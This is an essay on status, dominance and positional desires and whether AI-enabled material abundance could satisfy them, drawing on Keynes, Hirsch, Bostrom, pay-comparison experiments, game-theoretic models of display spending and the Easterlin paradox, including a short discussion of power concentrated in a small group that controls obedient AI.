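# Status, dominance and positional desires that material abundance cannot satisfy

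## What kinds of desire can wealth not satisfy?

A positional desire is one that a person can satisfy only by standing in a certain relation to other people. Everyone on a street can have enough to eat, but only one of them can have the largest house, however much they build. Economists usually treat such desires as a matter of spending, while psychologists study them as part of the human concern with rank. These desires have drawn fresh attention because advanced AI might bring about material abundance, or post-scarcity, in which machines produce goods so cheaply that meeting everyone's physical wants would cost almost nothing. If some desires outlast abundance, it could matter a good deal who has them and what those people control.

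### Two classes of need

The distinction between absolute and relative needs goes back at least to John Maynard Keynes's essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes defined absolute needs as those we feel whatever the situation of our fellow human beings, and relative needs as those we feel only if satisfying them lifts us above our fellows. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. Growth like this could satisfy absolute needs, perhaps sooner than people expect. But it may never satisfy relative needs, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they."

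Keynes then largely set relative needs aside. His conclusion that humanity might solve its economic problem within a century applies to absolute needs, and he did not estimate how much human striving is directed at relative ones. He expected some people to go on chasing wealth blindly, but thought the rest of us would be free to stop applauding them. That would discourage people who accumulate wealth to win applause, but not those who simply want to have more than others or to control them.

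An absolute desire, such as the desire for food, health or comfort, is one whose satisfaction depends only on what a person has. A positional good is one whose worth to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. Many goods satisfy an absolute desire and are also positional. A fast car shortens its owner's journeys and is also better than the neighbour's car. If everyone's car becomes twice as good, the journeys improve, but each car ranks where it did before.

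Some desires look positional but are for things that are physically scarce. A woman who loves one particular beach may well lose it to a higher bidder, because making everybody rich will not produce a second one. Her desire is still absolute, since she would be just as happy on her beach if everyone else had an equally lovely one. A person who wanted the best beach would be unhappy in that situation. Physical scarcity could matter a great deal in a rich world. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* calls the label "post-scarcity" slightly misleading because land would still run short and housing could absorb much of the new wealth, as it does in rich countries now. More land, or a good enough substitute, would ease that shortage, but nothing similar can ease a shortage of first places.

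Similarly, what looks like a wish for power may be a wish for safety. A man who surrounds his house with armed guards may be afraid of burglars and have no interest in ordering anyone about. If his safety were guaranteed some other way, he should stop wanting the guards. Philosophers would call his desire instrumental because he wants the guards for what they bring, and would call it intrinsic if he wanted them for themselves. Keynes made the same distinction about money when he separated the love of it as a possession from the love of it as a means to the enjoyments of life.

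People can care about high rank for its own sake or only for its benefits, which have usually included better food, better protection and a wider choice of partners. Abundance should weaken concern for rank's benefits, since it supplies many of them directly, but leave intrinsic concern for rank intact. Because rank and comfort have nearly always come together, the two concerns have nearly always produced the same behaviour. We can therefore learn little from how people compete under scarcity about what they would do without it.

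### Ranking above others, commanding them, being recognised by them

The ambition that people often loosely call "status" or "power" includes at least three desires, and abundance affects each of them differently.

One desire that wealth can't satisfy is the desire to rank above other people. This is a desire for status, which is how highly a person is regarded compared with others. Status doesn't always bring power over people. A chess champion, for example, has high status among chess players but can't tell them what to do.

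Another is the desire for power over others, meaning the ability to decide what they do or what happens to them. This differs from control over one's own life, which a hermit can have in full. It also differs from status. A customs officer who keeps a famous violinist waiting for three hours has power over her during that time, but nobody, including him, thinks he outranks her.

A separate desire is for recognition, which means being acknowledged as a person of worth by someone whose judgment one respects. A cabinetmaker may want other cabinetmakers to think well of the joints he makes without wanting to be thought a better craftsman than they are.

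These desires also differ in whether one person's gain is another's loss. A group of ten has only one first place, and whenever someone rises in a given ranking, someone else falls. Command requires people to be commanded, and the more of Ben's life Anna decides, the less of it Ben decides. Recognition has no such fixed total, since ten people can all respect one another. But the esteem must come from someone whose opinion matters to the person receiving it, and Hegel's argument that a master cannot get recognition from a slave depends on this condition.

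Status, dominance and positional desires are easy to confuse because a single role could satisfy all three. A king ranked above his subjects, gave them orders and received their homage. A technology that let someone keep giving orders without receiving homage would separate dominance from status.

### Prestige and dominance

Psychologists and anthropologists divide status by how people get it. *The evolution of prestige* (Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, 2001), the standard reference, distinguishes dominance, which rests on force or the threat of force, from prestige, which is deference that others give freely.

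Henrich and Gil-White explain prestige as a result of how people learn. Humans pick up most of their skills by copying, and some people are much better worth copying than others. Natural selection therefore favoured learners who could recognise the most successful people and imitate them. But to copy a skilled hunter properly, a learner has to spend a lot of time near him, and the hunter has no particular reason to allow it. So, according to the theory, learners also evolved a tendency to ingratiate themselves with the people they chose to copy, offering deference and favours in exchange for prolonged, close access and the information that came with it. Henrich and Gil-White checked the theory's predictions against data from across the social sciences.

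Dominance does not require such a bargain. The essay *Social Status*, on the blog Melting Asphalt, distinguishes dominant people, who take their perks, from prestigious people, who are given theirs by admirers. People also tend to avoid the dominant and seek out the prestigious. Violence is the crudest means to dominance, but whoever holds the only grain store in a famine can extract deference without it, so it makes sense for the term to cover control over what others need as well as violence and threats. Prestige can rest on generosity as well as on skill or knowledge.

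The distinction has held up in later research. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich review the research on dominance and find growing evidence that it matters in humans and is separate from prestige. Henrich is an author of both papers, so their agreement is less independent than it looks, but other researchers have also adopted the distinction. In *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) start from the same two routes to status in their work on social networks in rural Colombia.

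The two routes, dominance and prestige, correspond only loosely to the three desires. Either can put a person at the top of a ranking. Dominance is the more direct way to command, because a prestigious person has influence that followers are free to reject. Prestige is closer to recognition, though a celebrity may have millions of admirers without respecting the judgment of any of them.

If people began deferring to others in exchange for access to their skill and knowledge, the original reason for deference would disappear once machines could teach every skill better than any person. The disposition to defer might persist anyway. People still admire strong chess players, and The Economist notes that interest in chess has grown since IBM's Deep Blue first beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But chess is only one game, and its fans may admire the contest as much as the players' knowledge.

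### Ten people, a thousand times richer

Suppose a village has ten people. The poorest owns $1,000, the next $2,000, and so on up to the richest, who owns $10,000. Overnight everyone's wealth rises a thousandfold, and machines keep prices from rising, so everyone can buy a thousand times as much. The poorest villager now has $1 million and the richest $10 million.

Absolute desires do extremely well out of this. All ten can eat, heat their homes and see a doctor.

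The increase does nothing to satisfy the desire to rank above others. The ten villagers are in the same order, and the richest still owns ten times as much as the poorest and holds a little over 18% of the total. Only the gap in dollars has changed, from $9,000 to $9 million. A villager who measured rank by that gap would feel a difference, pleasant at the top and unpleasant at the bottom.

Money can buy a person higher rank, but only by lowering the rank of the people she passes. If the poorest villager's wealth were multiplied by a thousand, she would go from last place to first, but she would stay last if everyone else's wealth were multiplied by a thousand too.

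Making everyone richer does not satisfy anyone's wish to command others, and it frustrates that wish in people whose power depended on others' needs. Suppose a windfall enriches a whole village, so that the poorest villager has a million dollars and the richest is still ten times richer than she is. Before the windfall, he could hire her to scrub floors because she needed the wage to eat. Now she can refuse, though he might tempt her with something still scarce, such as a week on the good beach. If he had ruled by force instead, with a gun or a private guard, the windfall alone would not have changed his command.

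Recognition is the hardest desire to classify. Money can't make a cabinetmaker's peers think well of his joints, but it may help people gain recognition, though only indirectly. It may give a villager who used to work all day the time to do something that others respect, or spare her from having to beg.

Of the three desires, then, the change leaves ranking where it was, disturbs command and at most brushes recognition.

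### Positional goods in *Deep Utopia*

*Deep Utopia* (2024), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the fullest recent treatment of life after scarcity. It supposes that AI development goes well and that people reach a "post-instrumental" condition, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Bostrom calls the far end of this process technological maturity, the stage at which control over nature is close to the maximum possible.

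Bostrom thinks some limits would remain even in a "solved world". According to *New Book Summary* on the website ToSummarise, he holds that some are physical and others arise from the nature of what people value, such as status. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, he gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. One owns a 200-metre yacht, the other builds one of 210 metres, and the first then adds 20 metres to his. Economic growth can keep lengthening both yachts but can never satisfy both men. Bostrom therefore does not define a solved world as one that satisfies every preference. He expects that some people would still want more, but they couldn't get it by working, because machines would do all the work better and more cheaply.

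He seems fairly relaxed about this. According to The Economist, he regards some competition as a failure of coordination, and everyone would benefit if people agreed to stop. Other competition, such as sport, may be worth having for its own sake. He also considers people who can alter their own desires. The magazine expects people to still enjoy being ahead of others even after machines have surpassed everyone, and it mentions Fred Hirsch's argument from the 1970s that growth shifts desire towards positional goods.

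An agreement to stop competing should appeal to yacht owners who build bigger yachts only to avoid falling behind. But owners who want to win would be giving up what they were after, so they have to be offered something in return.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, thinks Bostrom makes too little of these limits. He names positional goods and control over other people as two separate, important exceptions to the idea that advanced technology could give people virtually anything they want. In many circumstances, he argues, these exceptions are enough to stop the world from ever feeling solved. His main reason is evolutionary. Once a lineage can copy itself and grow exponentially, its descendants will fill all available space and compete for it, even if they command nearly all the energy within reach of a civilisation expanding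 at almost the speed of light.

That argument is about finite resources, so it is closer to the beach example than to the yacht example. It gives a reason to expect rivalry in a very rich future, but it doesn't show that anyone would want to be ahead for its own sake. He makes a more relevant remark in passing, that control over others is beyond your reach unless you are the despot in a despotic society.

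Bostrom says little about despots in his book. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* remarks that the book barely touches on politics, and ToSummarise says it barely touches on the governance problems we would have to solve before reaching any utopia. Setting these subjects aside is a reasonable way to isolate the question of what makes a life meaningful, but it leaves out the case in which someone, such as a despot, owns the abundance.

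### A few people in control

In that case, a few people, the ruling group, control the most powerful AI and through it everyone else. The AI is obedient, meaning it reliably does what the person controlling it intends, whether or not that is good for others. It farms, builds, heals, polices and fights, so the group needs nobody else's labour. The group doesn't need anyone's loyalty either, because machines do the work of the soldiers, officials and engineers who could once have refused an order. The group could make every person on Earth rich at a cost too small for its members to notice.

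Most of these assumptions come from existing work on AI and power. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how the first part might come about. Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Their leaders have to persuade those people that the aims are good, or at least tolerable. AI workforces would remove that need, and Hadshar thinks a small group might even seize a government without any human help. Automation would also weaken the selfish reason governments now have to keep citizens healthy and content, which is that such citizens work harder, pay more tax and rebel less. Much of that reason would go if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. Hadshar does not think any of this is certain. Competition between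 AI companies might keep prices low and spread capable systems widely, and the runaway progress that would put one developer far ahead might never happen.

Rulers who lived off the labour of peasants had a material motive for keeping them at work and taking what they grew. Under the assumption of abundance, the ruling group has no such motive, because its members can satisfy every absolute desire they have, including the desire for a private beach, and still leave everyone else richer than anyone alive today. A member who objected to sharing that much wealth would need some other reason, such as fear of what rich and independent people might do, or a desire that other people's wealth would frustrate.

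## How much do people care about their rank?

Any ruling group would consist of people, so it helps to know how much people in general care about rank. Economists have studied what people say they would choose, how happy they are when their neighbours are richer, and what they do when they learn what a colleague earns. Psychologists have asked whether the desire for status is a basic human motive. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who still have to earn a living.

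### Giving up income to be ahead

Suppose you can choose between two incomes, and prices are the same either way. With the first, you earn $60,000 a year and everyone else earns $40,000. With the second, you earn $80,000 and everyone else earns $120,000. Someone who cares only about what money buys will take the second, while someone who takes the first gives up $20,000 a year to earn more than everyone else.

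In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway gave Americans, including students, choices of this kind about income and other goods. They found that people care about position much more for some goods than for others. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that quotes their results, lists physical attractiveness and intelligence among the most positional goods and vacation time as the least. In their second survey, published in 2005, health and safety were among the least positional. Respondents also cared more about their position for good things, such as meals out, than for bad ones, such as potholes and unpleasant dental work, which presumably hurts just as much when others have it too.

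Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the exercise in France and got mostly similar results. Solnick's later research suggests that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses", according to the University of Vermont, where she taught. If so, many people who want to be ahead of others might be satisfied with a small lead.

People don't have to live with the choices they make in a survey, so their answers may mislead in either direction. Some may choose the lower income because they suspect that prices would be higher in the richer world, even if the question rules this out. Others may be envious but not like to admit it. The surveys are a poor guide to how many people would actually give up a quarter of their income to be ahead. The differences between goods are harder to dismiss, because respondents who had simply misunderstood the format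 should have given positional answers about vacation time as readily as about intelligence.

### Richer neighbours

Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) uses reported happiness rather than imaginary choices. He compared Americans with others in their area of roughly 100,000 people and found that those with higher incomes than their neighbours were happier. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland cite similar results in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015). In England, people who earned more than others in their region of about 5,000 had higher life satisfaction. In Denmark, a comparison of people with some 200 neighbouring households found the same pattern in satisfaction with economic conditions. Findings from developing countries are more mixed.

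But rich neighbours change more than a person's place in the ranking. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) distinguishes four ways in which other people's income could matter: through public goods, through the cost of living, through expectations about one's own future income, and directly, through envy or goodwill. In Gallup polling data matched with median incomes for American ZIP codes and metropolitan areas, wellbeing tends to be higher where the immediate neighbourhood is richer, but lower where the wider region is richer. This may be because rich streets have good schools and little crime, while rich cities have expensive flats.

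It is difficult to use the happiness of people with rich neighbours to measure how much they dislike being outranked. Some of the harm may come from higher rents, which abundance might or might not bring down, and the benefits of good schools may mask some of the envy. Experiments can measure this dislike better by changing only what people know about others' incomes.

### Finding out what colleagues earn

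In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper launched a website where anyone could look up the pay of a California state employee. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) used it for an experiment, reported in *Inequality at Work*. They emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about the website, and a few days later they surveyed all staff at those campuses. About a fifth replied, and the main analysis covers 6,411 of them.

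The email raised the share who had used the website from 19% to almost 50%. Among people at the Los Angeles campus who looked because of the email, 87% checked the pay of colleagues in their own department, while only about a quarter looked up well-known university employees.

Card and colleagues describe a worker's satisfaction, apart from differences in individual taste, with the equation

S = u(w) + v(w − m)

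where w is her own pay and m is the pay of the colleagues she compares herself with. The first term, u, is the satisfaction she gets from her own pay, and the second, v, is how she feels about the difference. The model assumes that before she sees the website she supposes her colleagues earn what she does, so the difference is zero and so is v. Say she earns $50,000, and the website shows that the typical colleague earns $55,000. Her pay has not changed, so neither has u, but v now depends on a gap of minus $5,000. If her satisfaction falls, the comparison should be responsible.

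Satisfaction fell only among the lower paid. Among workers paid below the median for their department and type of job, the email reduced an index of satisfaction by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, roughly a fifth above the rate among staff who did not get the email. These averages include the many people who ignored the email. If the whole effect came from people who looked at the website because of the email, the effect on them would be about 3.6 times as large, or some 15 percentage points on the job-search question. The researchers treat that as an upper limit for staff as a whole, since the people who looked probably cared more than those who didn't.

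Learning that they were ahead did not make workers above the median any happier. The harm was concentrated in the bottom quarter of each department, and it followed a worker's rank more closely than the size of the pay gap in dollars. Workers seem to dislike being near the bottom more than they like being near the top. The one exception came when Card and colleagues compared academics with other academics across the whole campus instead of within departments. In that comparison, those above the median did become more satisfied. Academics may care more about their rank in the university than in their department.

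The email's mention of "pay inequality" might by itself have annoyed low-paid staff, so the researchers sent some employees a nearly identical email about a website listing only top administrators' pay. It had no detectable effect on low earners. The researchers also checked who had left the university two to three years later. Departures among the lowest-paid quarter rose by 2.3 percentage points, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether dissatisfied people acted on their survey answers.

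A harder problem is that the experiment can't distinguish workers who want to outrank their colleagues from those who want fair pay. The satisfaction index averages three answers, one of which is about whether the worker's wage is set fairly in relation to others in the department. A woman who discovers that a colleague earns more for the same work may feel cheated without wishing to outrank anyone, and equal pay would satisfy her.

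### Is a richer neighbour good news?

Other people's incomes may also contain information about one's own prospects. A junior clerk who learns that senior clerks are well paid has reason to expect higher pay later. If people cared only about such prospects, news that colleagues earn more should please the low paid and worry the high paid. Card and colleagues found that it displeased the low paid, so concern about prospects cannot by itself explain their result, and it may hide part of the effect of comparison. They don't rule out that prospects matter, though. The clerk might expect to earn more in the long run and still be less happy with her job now, perhaps because she will have to fight for the raise.

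A lottery avoids this problem because a neighbour's win isn't evidence about anyone else's career. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*, studied the Dutch Postcode Lottery, which each week picks a postcode at random and gives cash and a new BMW to the ticket holders who live there. A postcode covers about 19 households. In an earlier version, *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* (2008), they reported that about a third of the households in a typical winning postcode won, with an average prize of about eight months' income, while the other households won nothing but could see their neighbours win.

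Neighbours of winners spent more on cars and on the outsides of their homes. The economist Chris Blattman quotes a later draft in which a win next door raised a household's chance of buying a car within six months by almost seven percentage points. Most people who won BMWs turned them into cash. Neighbours can see each other's cars and house fronts, so the spending looks like an attempt to keep up. It could also be simpler imitation, since a household that already meant to replace its car may have done so after seeing a new one next door.

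Six months after the win, the neighbours were no less happy. This counts against the view that people suffer badly from being overtaken, but the winners were no happier either, and a measure of happiness that doesn't register eight months' income may be too insensitive to detect mild envy. People may also resent a lucky neighbour less than a colleague whose salary suggests that the boss thinks more of him. In two laboratory experiments that Card and colleagues cite, workers' effort depended heavily on their own wages and not at all on their co-workers', which adds to the doubt about how much comparison changes what people do.

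### Is the desire for status fundamental?

Anderson and colleagues approached the question from psychology, reviewing research across the social sciences to decide whether the desire for status is a fundamental motive rather than a mere want, such as a child's wish for ice cream. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone who seems able and willing to help them, which is close to what Henrich and Gil-White call prestige. The review excludes dominance and treats power as separate, so it does not show whether people have a basic desire to command others.

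"Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?" sets four conditions for a motive to count as fundamental. Satisfying the motive must affect long-term wellbeing and health, not just mood. The motive must drive many kinds of behaviour in many settings. It must not be a by-product of another motive. And it must appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, though it need not be equally strong in everyone. The paper derives nine predictions from these conditions, including that people watch closely for changes in status, prefer groups in which they rank higher, and react strongly to the threat of losing their standing.

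They conclude that the desire for status is fundamental. Some of their evidence comes from earlier work by Anderson and others on friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, which found that people whose peers respected and looked up to them reported greater wellbeing. On average, a person one standard deviation higher in status was 0.45 standard deviations higher in wellbeing. When the same researchers followed business students into their first jobs, wellbeing rose among those who gained status in the move and fell among those who lost it.

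Some psychologists, including Mark Leary, have suggested that people seek status because they want to be accepted and liked. Anderson and colleagues reply that status and acceptance are different, since a group can be very fond of a member whom nobody looks up to. In several of the studies they review, status still predicted wellbeing after the researchers controlled for how accepted people felt.

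That reply is persuasive, but it leaves unclear whether people want rank or only respect. The largest study in the review, by Louis Tay and Ed Diener, covered more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. Respect predicted people's long-term positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of any other need in the study. The researchers measured respect by asking whether people felt that others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something. Everybody in a country could answer yes to both, so the finding is strong evidence that people want something like recognition, but much weaker evidence that they want to be above anyone. The studies that asked whom people look up to, or compared incomes within a neighbourhood, are more relevant to rank, but they are smaller or their results are easier to explain in other ways.

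### Wanting rank for what it brings

Even people who clearly want to be ahead may want it for the benefits, some of which abundance would supply anyway. Anderson and colleagues argue that these benefits, which they say include influence over joint decisions, would give people a strong reason to pursue status even if evolution had not. Their test of whether the desire for status is a by-product of another motive focuses on the need to belong, and does not separate status from its benefits.

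The choice surveys also leave open whether people care about rank in itself. Solnick and Hemenway's respondents may have been picking out the goods that help them compete. Intelligence helps people win university places and well-paid jobs, and attractiveness helps them win partners, so it is useful to have more of either than one's rivals. A long holiday gives no such advantage, and it is just as good however much time off the neighbours get. Machines that did all the work would make the competition for jobs pointless, but not obviously the competition for partners.

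Two experiments come closer to isolating a concern for rank itself. In the Californian study, the email showed low-paid staff where they stood without changing anyone's pay or position. A worker might still have worried that low pay meant her manager had a low opinion of her, which could affect her future. Such worries are less likely to explain the results of the other experiment, by Anderson and others, in which participants imagined meeting somebody with either a great deal of respect and influence or very little. Those who imagined the more respected person, and so felt lower in status themselves, afterwards reported lower wellbeing, though they had lost nothing. But an effect produced by a few minutes of imagining may not last long.

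There is an evolutionary reason to expect people to have some concern for rank even when it no longer benefits them. If high rank brought our ancestors food and mates, natural selection could have made people want rank for its own sake, just as it made them like sugar even when they have plenty to eat. Anderson and colleagues give this account as one of their reasons for expecting the desire for rank to be fundamental. The account is plausible, but it doesn't show how strong the desire is today.

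### How people differ

People differ a good deal in how much they care about rank. Given the same choice between two imaginary incomes, one person may accept the lower income to be ahead of others, while another may take the higher one. It is hard to predict who will choose which. Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey found that age, gender and income had no significant influence, but other research quoted in *Mea Culpa* found that women cared more than men about relative income, and that students of economics, law and social science made more positional choices than students of technology and natural science. In California, women were about five percentage points less likely than men to look at the pay website. Roughly half of the staff who received the email had not used the website by the time of the survey, although some may never have opened the message.

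Anderson and colleagues accept that people differ in the strength of even their fundamental motives, partly because of genes and early experience. So a desire can be universal and still be mild in most people. The 2005 survey found no effect of income, and thus no sign that well-off respondents cared less about being ahead. This is perhaps the most suggestive result for a richer world. But surveys of this kind reach few millionaires, and even fewer people who have sought to lead a country.

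## Does competition for status ease as everyone gets richer?

Keynes thought growth might never satisfy relative needs, but he did not ask whether people would try more or less hard to satisfy them as they got richer. Comfortable people might lose interest in being ahead, or they might pursue it harder because they had little else left to strive for. The economist Fred Hirsch expected them to pursue it harder. His book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) introduced the term "positional goods".

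### Hirsch's argument

Hirsch divided the economy into a material part and a positional part. Supply in the material economy can grow indefinitely, because people keep learning to make more from the same raw materials. The positional economy consists of things that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or that get worse as more people use them (definition quoted in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*).

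A town might have a hundred households but only ten houses overlooking the harbour. If every income doubled, food and furniture would take a smaller part of each budget, and families would have more to bid for a view. If the ten richest families already lived in those houses, they would probably still live there, at a higher price. Where a good has no price, people compete in other ways. If the best jobs go to the best-qualified tenth of applicants, everyone may study for longer and end up in the same order. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better, an image that gave The Harvard Crimson's 1977 review of his book its title, *Progress on Tiptoe*.

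Hirsch concluded that positional goods take a growing share of family spending as incomes rise, and that growth therefore becomes less effective at satisfying people's wants. His *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* lists social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership among the desires that no amount of growth can satisfy. *The Economist* suggests that the pattern may continue even after AI has made most other things cheap.

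Hirsch's category is very wide and includes quiet roads and harbour views, which people may want for their own sake. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods have an inherently limited supply but thinks Hirsch drew needlessly gloomy conclusions from it. Many goods are also only partly positional. Hirsch's son Donald, looking back after 25 years, pointed out that education can make a whole workforce more productive while also sorting people for the best jobs. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put its course materials online for free, the number of places at the university did not change, and MIT stressed that the materials were not the same as an MIT education.

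People won't necessarily spend a growing share of their income on positional goods just because the supply is fixed. If rank becomes expensive enough, some people may give up on it. What each person does depends on what everyone else spends, so this is a problem for game theory.

### A game of display

*Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) models a society in which people care about their rank in the consumption of one visible good. Each person divides her income between that good and everything else. In the Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only her own spending, everyone spends a wastefully large amount on the visible good.

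A small version of the game has an exact solution. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $100,000. A person with income z spends x on display. Her rank is the share of the population that spends less on display than she does, and her satisfaction is

(z − x) × rank

Suppose also that richer people always display more, and write x(z) for what someone with income z spends. The order of display is then the same as the order of income, so a person with income z outranks a share z of the population. She could instead imitate someone with income t by spending x(t). That would give her rank t and leave her with z − x(t), so her satisfaction would be

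(z − x(t)) × t

At the best choice of t, a small change in either direction gains her nothing, which means that the derivative with respect to t is zero:

z − x(t) − t x′(t) = 0

In equilibrium nobody gains by imitating anyone else, so the best choice must be t = z. Substituting and rearranging gives

x(z) + z x′(z) = z

The left side is the derivative of z times x(z), and the right side is the derivative of z²/2. Both quantities are zero when z is zero, so they are equal at every income, and

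x(z) = z/2

In this example, everyone spends half her income on display, and a woman's satisfaction is the money she has left multiplied by the share of people she outranks. A woman with $60,000 spends $30,000 and outranks 60% of people, so her satisfaction is 18,000. If she spent $35,000, she would outrank 70% but have only $25,000 left, and her satisfaction would fall to 17,500. It would also fall to 17,500 if she spent $25,000, because she would outrank only 50%.

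If everyone cut their spending on display by nine-tenths, the ranking would stay the same and everyone would have far more left to enjoy. But anyone who cut back alone would fall in the ranking.

Suppose every income doubles, so that incomes run from 0 to 2. Someone with income z now outranks only a share z/2 of the population, and imitating a person with income t gives her (z − x(t)) × t/2. The factor of 1/2 doesn't change the best choice of t, so the same equation follows and x is again z/2. The woman who had $60,000 now has $120,000. She spends $60,000 on display and still outranks 60% of people. The competition has not eased, although she is better off, with twice as much left over.

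### Richer societies and more equal ones

*Status, affluence, and inequality* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2009) finds that higher incomes for all make everyone better off as long as incomes do not become less spread out. It also finds that people in a richer society are less satisfied at each level of income. These results are compatible because the first compares people at the same rank and the second compares people with the same income. If everybody else's income doubles, a woman who still has $60,000 outranks only 30% of people and her satisfaction halves, whereas a woman who keeps her rank gains. In the general model, almost everyone at a given income also spends more on display in the richer society, although in the small example that spending stays the same.

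The condition about spread matters because equality makes this kind of competition fiercer. In the earlier draft of their first paper, Hopkins and Kornienko (2002) found that people on low incomes spend more on display and are worse off in a more equal society. The small game gives the same result. The table shows how a woman who outranks 20% of people fares in each of four societies.

| Society | Her income | Spent on display | Left over | Satisfaction |
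|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes from $0 to $100,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2,000 |
| Every income doubled | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 4,000 |
| $20,000 added to every income | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | 2,000 |
| Same average, but incomes from $25,000 to $75,000 | $35,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 | 1,000 |

An equal gift to everyone does her no good, because the people just below her can use theirs to overtake her, and she has to spend all of hers on keeping her place. She has more income in the last society than in the first but is less satisfied, because incomes there are so close together that people can overtake many rivals with a little extra display.

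This would be bad news for anyone who hopes to share out the wealth of a post-scarcity world in equal payments, but it relies on the harsh assumption that a person in last place gets no satisfaction from anything she owns. If satisfaction is instead what a person has left after spending on display, multiplied by one plus her rank, the poorest in the first society would spend nothing on display and the richest would spend a quarter of their income. An equal gift would then make everyone better off.

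The results also change if people care about how far behind they are, not just how many people are ahead of them. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins, 2021) shows that greater inequality can then raise spending on display and make people worse off at every income. The Californian pay experiment supported rank over distance, but Hopkins cites one study that tested the two directly and found that a mixture fitted best. The models therefore give no firm reason to think that equality makes status competition worse.

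### When does the share rise or fall?

In the small game, the share of income spent on display stays constant because rank is assumed to multiply the value of what a person has left. Doubling her income doubles both what rank is worth to her and what she spends on display. Diminishing returns to ordinary consumption don't by themselves change this. If satisfaction depended on rank multiplied by the square root of what she had left, she would spend two-thirds of her income on display in rich and poor societies alike. If rank were instead worth a fixed sum to her, say $10,000, she would never pay more than that for it, and the share would shrink towards zero as she got richer.

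Brekke, Howarth and Nyborg (1998), in *Are there Social Limits to Growth?*, work out when Hirsch's prediction holds. In their simplest model everyone has the same income, and status is a person's own consumption divided by the average. A further dollar of consumption brings some comfort and some status. The ratio of the first benefit to the second is

c^γ

where c is the level of consumption and γ is a number below 1 that is higher when comfort makes up more easily for a lack of status. At a consumption level of 1 the two benefits are equal. Now let consumption grow a hundredfold. If γ is ½, comfort provides ten times as much of the benefit as status does. If γ is −½, status provides ten times as much as comfort, as Hirsch would expect. If γ is zero, the case of logarithmic utility, the two stay equal for ever.

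Growth makes comfort plentiful, which strengthens the appeal of status, but it also makes status more expensive, because people have to outdo others who consume more. Either effect can be stronger. Brekke and colleagues do not estimate γ, so their paper shows only that Hirsch's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. Even when the share of income that people spend on status stays constant, the amount they spend grows with their incomes.

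They also point out that people compete for status in societies much poorer than those that worried Hirsch. In 1897 the anthropologist Franz Boas described how a chief of the Kwakiutl people of the Pacific Northwest would burn blankets or a canoe at a potlatch to shame a rival who could not afford to destroy as much.

### Has growth made people happier?

If people cared only about their rank, growth that everyone shared would not change average happiness. The economist Richard Easterlin reported something like this in 1974. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the modern version of his claim, which is that richer people and countries are happier at any one time, but countries whose economies grow faster don't become happier any faster over the long run. Easterlin's original explanation relied heavily on comparison. A raise makes people happier if their neighbours don't get one,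 but when everyone's income rises, so does the standard by which they judge their own.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, dispute the facts. Using data from many more countries, they relate wellbeing to the logarithm of income, which treats each doubling of income equally, and find no income above which wellbeing stops rising. They also find that wellbeing rises with income about as steeply between countries as within them. If comparison with neighbours explained most of the benefit of a high income, the slope within countries should be much steeper, because people compare themselves mainly with their compatriots. They find that happiness also rises as economies grow over time, though they acknowledge considerable uncertainty about how much.

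O'Connor, who has written several papers with Easterlin, replies that many critics confuse recoveries with long-run growth. Happiness falls in a recession and rises afterwards, so data covering a short period may show happiness and income moving together even if neither boom nor bust has a lasting effect. He and Easterlin studied up to 123 countries and found that, even on their largest estimate, growth one percentage point faster every year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. Nigeria's economy more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while life satisfaction fell.

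In *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) use Gallup data for more than 150 countries from 2009 to 2019. They find that income raises happiness in poor countries but has no significant effect of its own in rich countries once they account for factors such as health and social support. O'Connor rejects the idea that growth helps poor countries more, because he finds no sign of it in long-run trends. The Gallup data cover only a decade, which may be too short to settle the matter.

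The newest challenge to the paradox is that people may have changed how they use the happiness scale. Someone who rates her life 7 out of 10 may be happier than her grandmother was when she gave the same rating. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) compare how Americans rated their lives at the time with how people later rated the same years, allowing for errors of memory. They treat the remaining gap as evidence that people had begun to grade more strictly. After this correction, American wellbeing rises substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, and the paradox disappears. But people would also give these answers if their standards had risen and they really felt no better. Prati and Senik say that no study has yet conclusively separated the two explanations.

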